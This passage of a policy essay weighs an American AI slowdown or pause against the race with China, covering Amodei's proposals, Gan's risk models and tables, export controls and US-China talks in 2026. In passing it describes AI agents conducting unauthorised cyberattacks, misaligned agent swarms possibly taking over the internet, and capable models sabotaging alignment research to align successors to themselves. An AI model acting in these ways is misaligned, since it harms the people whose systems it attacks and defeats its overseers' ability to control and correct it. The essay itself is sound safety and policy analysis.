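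That is an argument for a law, and Amodei now wants one too. A law would bind every company at once. It would also deal with the competition problem because, as Felstead points out, following a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. Amodei's version would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would let the government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. It would also forbid training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

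IFP, the think tank that made the chip projections, also proposes conditional rules, which would shift compute from automated AI research to safety or to new uses of AI once certain thresholds were passed. These rules would cause no delay if safety research kept up, but would amount to a pause if it fell far behind. Because nobody can say in advance how much of the American lead they would use, they would need a limit based on how close China was.

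Some critics oppose any slowdown. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win the AI race: providing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would endanger both. The plan's outside inspections and power to withdraw a model are hard to apply to open-weight models, in which China already leads. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

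His point about open-weight models has merit, but a law limited to the frontier would not affect most current American ones, since the best of them is about six months behind the frontier. His claim about superintelligence is a fair objection to a year-long pause that starts from a lead of six months or less, but a 14-day wait would shorten that lead by less than half a month.

In June, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and Trump has since resisted calls for new safety rules. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies start publishing audited figures on their compute now, so that a later law could build on a working system. Companies might accept this even while they refuse a cap, because it would cost little and would not require anyone to slow down.

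## Would the time gained make AI safer?

Extra months would probably make AI safer if companies spent them on safety research, but nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk. People who agree that AI is dangerous therefore disagree about whether a lead of six months, or even two years, is enough.

### What the time is for

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of that year could barely act on their own and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", because researchers can now watch a capable model misbehave, change how they train it, and check whether the behaviour goes away.

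Interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings, is one field that could benefit from the extra time. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an accurate MRI scan of a model, and acknowledged that AI as a whole was ahead of the field and advancing quickly.

The time is also meant for outside evaluation and for securing laboratories. Amodei wants evaluators from groups such as METR, which tests AI models, to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Evaluators have begun this work at Anthropic. A company can estimate how long it will take to bring in evaluators or secure its servers, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to align a very capable model.

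In September, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, that could happen between March and September 2027, and even a few months' delay would add a lot to the time left to prepare.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei hopes an extra year or two would be enough to greatly reduce the risks, and in November he wrote that the right choices could make them "very small". Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The group does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. It calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

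Part of this disagreement is about which standard of safety to apply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A strict cap on risk that still kept the US ahead of China would lower this to about 40%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is still far from very small.

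Neither side has much evidence about how fast safety research works. Amodei points to the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, which are good evidence that misalignment is a real problem, but not that a year of research would fix it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" is also a judgment.

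The value of the extra time depends heavily on how much safety research AI can do itself. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at every stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't be catastrophic, and that automated alignment research would help a lot. If AI could do years of this work in months, a six-month lead would allow for years' worth of research. But researchers would be relying on models before knowing whether they can be trusted. Lifland and colleagues worry that sufficiently capable models could sabotage the research and align the next model to themselves.

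The measures now under discussion would also gain much less than a year. Lifland projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every new model would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

### How much risk does a month of research remove?

Gan calculates the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI over the same 18 months as the catch-up simulation, from when AI has automated software engineering to when it surpasses human experts. This risk comes from two sources.

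*State hazard* is the danger of having a capable model at all. Every month in use gives the model another chance to act against its developers' intentions, so this danger continues during a pause. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes, and it stops during a pause. Safety knowledge lowers both:

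monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger. Knowledge gained now also protects against later models, unless it goes out of date.

If researchers learned nothing, slowing down steadily would increase the risk of catastrophe, because the world would take all the same steps but spend more months with each dangerous model. In that case, Gan finds that stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting research compute raises the risk by about five percentage points.

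Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the normal level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan derived that number from the AI Futures Project's judgments, by treating the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and working out how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. So the model isn't independent evidence that a pause works, but it is useful for seeing how the answer changes with the assumption.

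The table applies Gan's formulas to a halt at the start of the 18 months. During the halt, companies move their capability-research compute to safety, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast as normal. Afterwards, they develop at the original pace. The table leaves out China and always uses a 75% risk without a halt.

| Length of halt | Risk if research is as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | A tenth as productive |
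|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 71% |
| 9 months | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| 12 months | 15% | 38% | 68% |
| 24 months | 3% | 16% | 61% |

If Gan's assumption is right, a halt of seven to nine months, which is probably as long as the US could manage today, would cut the risk to between 24% and 32%. If research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, no plausible American lead is long enough. Even a ten-year halt would leave a risk of 23%, about half of it from keeping the existing models running in the meantime.

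The starting figure of 75% is also a judgment, and a high one. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The 12-month halt in the table would reduce a starting risk of 10% to about 1%. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that AI research is quickly becoming automated, but finds it less clear that this poses severe risks. It recommends preparing to pace development in case that becomes necessary.

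Uncertainty about how productive safety research is also makes it hard for a government to promise both low risk and a short delay. Gan considers a cap on danger of about 1.6% per company per month, with no more than 12 months of delay. Without safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Bringing it under the cap would take at least 17 months with every chip used for safety research, and the two promises allow 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government could not keep both promises under any rule. At half the assumed productivity, a company that slowed down just enough to obey the cap would finish 25 months late, about four times the current American lead.

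### What if China keeps racing?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds to its model a Chinese programme that learns about safety half as fast as the American one. In this model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race, and 29% if the US first halts for 12 months to do safety research. The Chinese programme accounts for about ten percentage points of that 29%.

These figures assume that the danger from both programmes ends as soon as one country finishes, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other's. If both programmes run to completion instead, the risk is 99% with a race and 94% with an American halt. The halt achieves little in this case because China still builds equally capable AI, with less safety knowledge. If Chinese developers learned about safety as fast as American ones normally do, the risk with a halt would fall from 94% to 62%. If they kept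 their slower programme but also adopted half of American safety progress, it would fall to 47%. This is a strong reason for American companies to publish their safety research.

Gan also tests other American policies while China races:

| US policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month halt with safety research | 29% | 94% |
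| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers, with no slowdown | 57% | 99% |
| Using only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies raise the risk in the first column above that of an unrestrained race. Both come from the AI Futures Project's list of options, and the group considers a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, the best regime if a government could run it well. Without a rival, the cap lowers the risk from the American programme from 75% to 65%, and the policy on older models lowers it to 68%.

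A cap on model capability and a rule that researchers must use older models both backfire because they slow the US down late. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. The cap has no effect until models become dangerous, and then it holds the US at that level. The rule causes most of its delay near the end, when the newest models are improving fastest. China draws close while both countries have highly capable models, and its programme contributes 47 points of the risk under the cap, up from 13 in the race.

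This argument is good against rules that only take effect near the end, but weaker against the waiting periods companies are considering now. In the companion paper, Gan makes researchers use models from 21 months earlier, a far longer lag than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted or the 60 to 90 days it recommends.

Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay out, but they can be too strict. At a research share of 0.85%, the smallest that keeps the US ahead in this scenario, American development takes almost four years, and most of the risk comes from China. This policy still has the lowest risk in the second column, because China has so little American progress to copy that it also advances slowly and has more time to build up its own safety knowledge.

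Moving compute from customers to safety lowers the risk from 80% to 57% without using any of the lead, which is almost half the reduction from the 12-month halt. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gets a similar result for a single company with no rival. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower, without delaying any model. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from its services during the period. In these scenarios, the US can get much of the benefit without a lead over China, as long as companies are willing to sell less.

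The same model gives a rough estimate of what chip controls add. Slowing Chinese research by a quarter, roughly what today's controls have probably done, would let the US halt for longer and lower the risk from 29% to 24%. Halving the rate at which China learns from American companies, for instance through better laboratory security, would lower it to 18%. Gan probably exaggerates the advantage of security, because in the model China copies so much of its progress from the US.

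### When should the US spend its lead?

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a halt is at the beginning. The danger per month is about 250 times higher at the end of a full-speed run than at the start, so an early halt adds little danger, and whatever researchers learn during it makes all later development safer. A month of delay reduces danger less the later it comes. After about month 17, even a halt devoted to safety research adds more danger than it removes, because companies are already running very dangerous models and little development remains to be made safer.

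Researchers may learn less from early models than from later ones. Amodei's point about bacteria also applies to today's models if models that could cause a catastrophe work very differently. Gan tests this by making safety research three times as productive at the end as at the start, and by letting half of early knowledge go out of date. Either change alone barely moves the best date to halt. Together they move it to month nine, but halting too early adds little risk in this scenario, because the risk is 30% for halting immediately and 27% for waiting until month nine.

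Waiting looks better if AI develops more slowly. When Gan doubles the period to 36 months and keeps China racing, the best halt begins around month 15 and leaves a risk of 49%. But waiting might also force the US to halt for less time, which a single-country calculation misses. If the US races first in the 18-month scenario, the time China needs to catch up with a halted US falls from 12 months to as little as 9.9.

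"Early" in these results means soon after AI has fully automated software engineering, so the results do not settle whether the US should halt today, as Lifland wants it to. Spending most of the lead now would leave little of it for dealing with a model that turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

A halt also affects what happens after it ends, because companies can keep adding chips during it. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that restarts after 12 months needs only an eighth of its compute, rather than half, to develop at its original pace. It could use the rest for safety or to develop faster than before.

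In Gan's model, faster progress does not necessarily raise the risk, because the world spends less time with each dangerous AI system. For this reason, a 12-month halt at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the monthly danger from each advance. If people make more mistakes when they rush, a sprint after the halt could undo some of its benefit. The AI Futures Project worries similarly about chips that sit unused under an international agreement and are all put to use when it ends. A law that imposed a halt should therefore also limit how much compute companies can put into capability research when they restart.

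## How would China respond?

If American companies slowed down, China could race to close the gap, carry on much as before, or agree to limits on both countries. Carrying on looks most likely if the slowdown lasts a year or less. Xi Jinping has called for cooperation on AI safety, and the two governments have begun to talk about it, but no known agreement between them from 2026 limits how capable a model may become.

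The earlier estimates of how long the US could slow down assume that Chinese developers don't change what they do in response. Under that assumption, a US with six times the compute and a six-month lead could halt for about nine months. If China doubled its research compute, for instance by moving chips away from serving customers, the catch-up equation gives about seven months. Pacing would be affected more, because the US could no longer stay ahead at half speed.

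### Would China race harder?

Many people in Washington think China is already racing. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman assumed so in a January article in Foreign Affairs, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). If they are right, an American slowdown would not change China's pace much, because Chinese companies already want to move faster but lack the chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026) that Chinese companies all say they are short of compute. He expects that without the controls, China would use state subsidies to build some of the world's largest data centres.

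Chinese AI companies have shown no sign of waiting for the Americans. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Amodei first called for pacing, and about 100 days after its previous model. But American companies had barely slowed down by then, so this is weak evidence of how China would react to a real halt.

Beijing could also order companies to pool their chips. McGuire says that the Chinese government views the United States as its number one adversary, and a visible American halt might persuade Beijing that a short, concentrated effort would win. But that effort would take time to organise, and a halt of a few months might end before the effort produced much.

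China's policy on chip imports suggests less urgency. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Washington has approved few sales, which may also discourage buyers. But Chinese companies smuggle and rent large numbers of chips about as powerful as the H200, so the lack of orders probably reflects Beijing's wishes more than their own. If Beijing expected the next year or two to decide the race, it probably wouldn't turn down compute now to become self-sufficient later.

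### What did the talks of 2026 produce?

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the US to lift its export controls. According to *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until the controls were lifted.

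Singer thought new talks had a better chance because China had started to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May, and their governments then planned a first round of talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

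During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China and the US agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups it created.

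This incident hotline could be useful during a slowdown. If an AI agent broke into another country's systems without anyone's permission, as agents have already done to American and Australian targets, a call could stop the other government from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But neither government would learn from the hotline what the other was training.

On November 16, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the US of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the US persisted (Global Times' *China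 strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

The meeting went ahead anyway. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but Xinhua's account does not mention this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on AI safety but does not explain what the guardrails are.

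Trump used the same occasion to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American president thus argued against rules in Shenzhen, although American supporters of a slowdown usually worry that China would be the one to refuse joint limits. Xi also has less to lose from his position, since the country that is behind gains from anything that slows the one ahead. He and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

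### Do the controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of the controls think the controls make an agreement more likely. China has more reason to accept limits if it expects to lose an open race, and the US can offer to relax the controls in return. The controls also lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for negotiations. Lifland adds that by pausing first, the US could show China that it was serious.

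The US may be unwilling to trade chips for safety commitments, which weakens its leverage. Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. If that is American policy, China cannot get the controls eased by agreeing to a pause. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, so Beijing may prefer to wait them out.

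The controls also make American talk of safety look like a tactic. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China fear that American companies use safety concerns to control the technology, and that requests to share safety data are a way to steal Chinese secrets. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration wanted an AI summit because it feared that China was getting ahead. They might explain an American pause the same way, particularly if it came with tighter controls. Beijing has already dismissed Amodei's plan, which combines the two, as a Cold War script.

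American sceptics disagree about what China wants from an agreement. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, says Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and knows it is behind. But McGuire says Chinese officials distrust arms control because they think the US used it to defeat the Soviet Union. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, also finds Chinese strategists sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. McGuire and Zhao's account better fits the failure in Geneva, but Xi's recent statements fit either view.

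Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in 2022 but now argues, in a New York Times article summarised by The Wire China, that they have failed. He says the US and China should make an agreement on AI safety, as the US and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

In the podcast with McGuire, Mallaby says that in 2022 the US had to choose between keeping powerful AI from China and keeping it from terrorists or rogue states. By treating China as the enemy, he says, the US lost the partner it needed against the others. He proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave countries access to civilian nuclear power if they did not build nuclear weapons. The US and China would both stop releasing powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are downloaded, and would supply AI to other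 countries on safe terms. He thinks the two could impose the rule on everyone else, since only they can build frontier AI on their own.

McGuire replies that the Biden administration considered working with China but rejected the idea because it did not expect China to cooperate in good faith and thought the US could hold a lasting lead. He says the two countries could still agree on shared dangers while competing fiercely. For example, the US and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on locks that prevent anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon, and no government wants an AI model that makes biological weapons easy to build.

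Even if Mallaby is right, his bargain would not give the US more time, because both countries would keep building better models. It would only limit who can obtain powerful ones. It would also require more of China than of the US, because the strongest known Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed.

AI safety researchers have a similar disagreement. Zilan Qian argues that calling export controls "AI safety" makes it harder to promote safety in China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, accepts that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to support a policy aimed at their country. But it points out that safety contacts have continued under the controls, with some success on companies' safety frameworks. It says this is partly because the US government and RAND work on the controls, while other groups, such as METR and Concordia,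 talk to Chinese developers.

The events of 2026 partly support that reply. Talks resumed while the controls were in force and continued despite a new restriction in the week of a summit. But they resumed only after Trump had agreed to sell China H200s, which may have helped, and they have not yet dealt with anything as difficult as a limit on capabilities.

### Should Washington ease the controls?

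One group wants looser controls because it thinks superintelligence is far away, and another because it thinks superintelligence may be so close that only a joint pause would be safe.

The Brookings essay, published in February 2026, makes the first case. It argues that the toughest controls made sense only if the US could reach superintelligence within a few years with chips that China lacked. The essay said that progress from larger models seemed to have "hit a wall" and that competing models had become hard to tell apart. If so, the controls were shutting American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaving it to Chinese chipmakers, for little benefit. The essay therefore supported Trump's decision to license H200s.

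AI has not reached the plateau that the essay's argument depended on. Since February, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen above its earlier trend, and AI's cyber abilities have jumped. This doesn't show exactly when superintelligence will arrive, but by the essay's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger. Lost sales and Chinese self-reliance, which the essay also raises, are still drawbacks of the policy.

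Some people want looser controls to make a pause possible. They fear that superintelligence is close and think both countries should stop, but that the main obstacle is that each expects the other to race. They therefore want the US to build trust and avoid hostile measures. They argue that a long American lead may even be a problem, since China is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority and the US would have more to give up in an equal deal.

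The usual reply is that countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. If China first received as many chips as the US, it would be in a better position to race and would have less reason to stop. The controls have also been in place since 2022, so easing them now would not undo the damage to trust. This reply seems right about easing the controls with nothing in return. It does not rule out easing them as one term of an agreement, but that could make the agreement harder to enforce.

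### How long could a joint pause last?

Gan extends the catch-up model to a joint pause, in which both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Its main advantage over a halt by the US alone is that it can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% for a US halt of the same length. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, but the US could not halt alone for that long without losing its lead. Gan again assumes that the danger ends when one country finishes its programme. If both countries later finish theirs, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

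Either country might cheat. During the pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A secret Chinese programme that started later would have more compute, so it would take less time to overtake the paused American models. It would take 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started one year in and 5.7 months if it started two years in.

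Gan assigns a value to each outcome to work out when a country would gain by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both respect the pause and 1.0 in an open race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. With a 32% chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than honouring the agreement.

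The inspectors have to find the secret programme before it overtakes. As the pause goes on they have less time, so keeping the chance at 32% costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret Chinese programme needs to overtake | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
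| 18 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, just before month 19, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost month 32, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the US needed two months to restart its research after discovering a breach, the agreement would last only to month 11. If China were required to match American safety research, the agreement would last to month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

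Gan chose these values for illustration, so month 19 is not a forecast. The decline is more reliable than the date because it follows from the growth in compute and appears in every version of the model that gives a country any time to respond. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If China cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the US did not respond, China would overtake the US, but the US would still finish first after restarting.

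The Chinese programme in this example is also much weaker than the real one. In the version closest to a sixfold American compute lead, the agreement lasts only two and a half months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about a year and a half, based on interpolation between Gan's figures. Cheap, reliable inspection therefore matters even more in practice than in the main example.

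The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have each country declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities. But it includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than the agreement in Gan's main example.

### Should the controls stay in place during a pause?

Gan's results give the US a reason to keep the controls after China agrees to pause. If China had as much compute as the US, deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Allowing unrestricted chip sales in exchange for a pause would make the pause shorter.

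The export controls would not stop the decline, because China would still add chips of its own. Limiting the growth of AI compute in both countries would work better. If neither country's compute grew, a secret programme would need as long to overtake in the second year as in the first.

China would also need protection against American cheating. Gan's main example assumes that China always has 12 months to respond to a secret American advance. If that time also shrinks as American compute grows, the agreement lasts only until about month 12. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to demand inspections of American data centres, or a limit on American chips, before accepting controls on Chinese compute.

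Rented compute might be a compromise. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests restricting chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with checks for dangerous work. It admits China would probably find this condescending. But during a pause, the data centre's operator could watch for frontier training and cut off any customer that attempted it. The US government could license such rentals under the November rule, without a new law.
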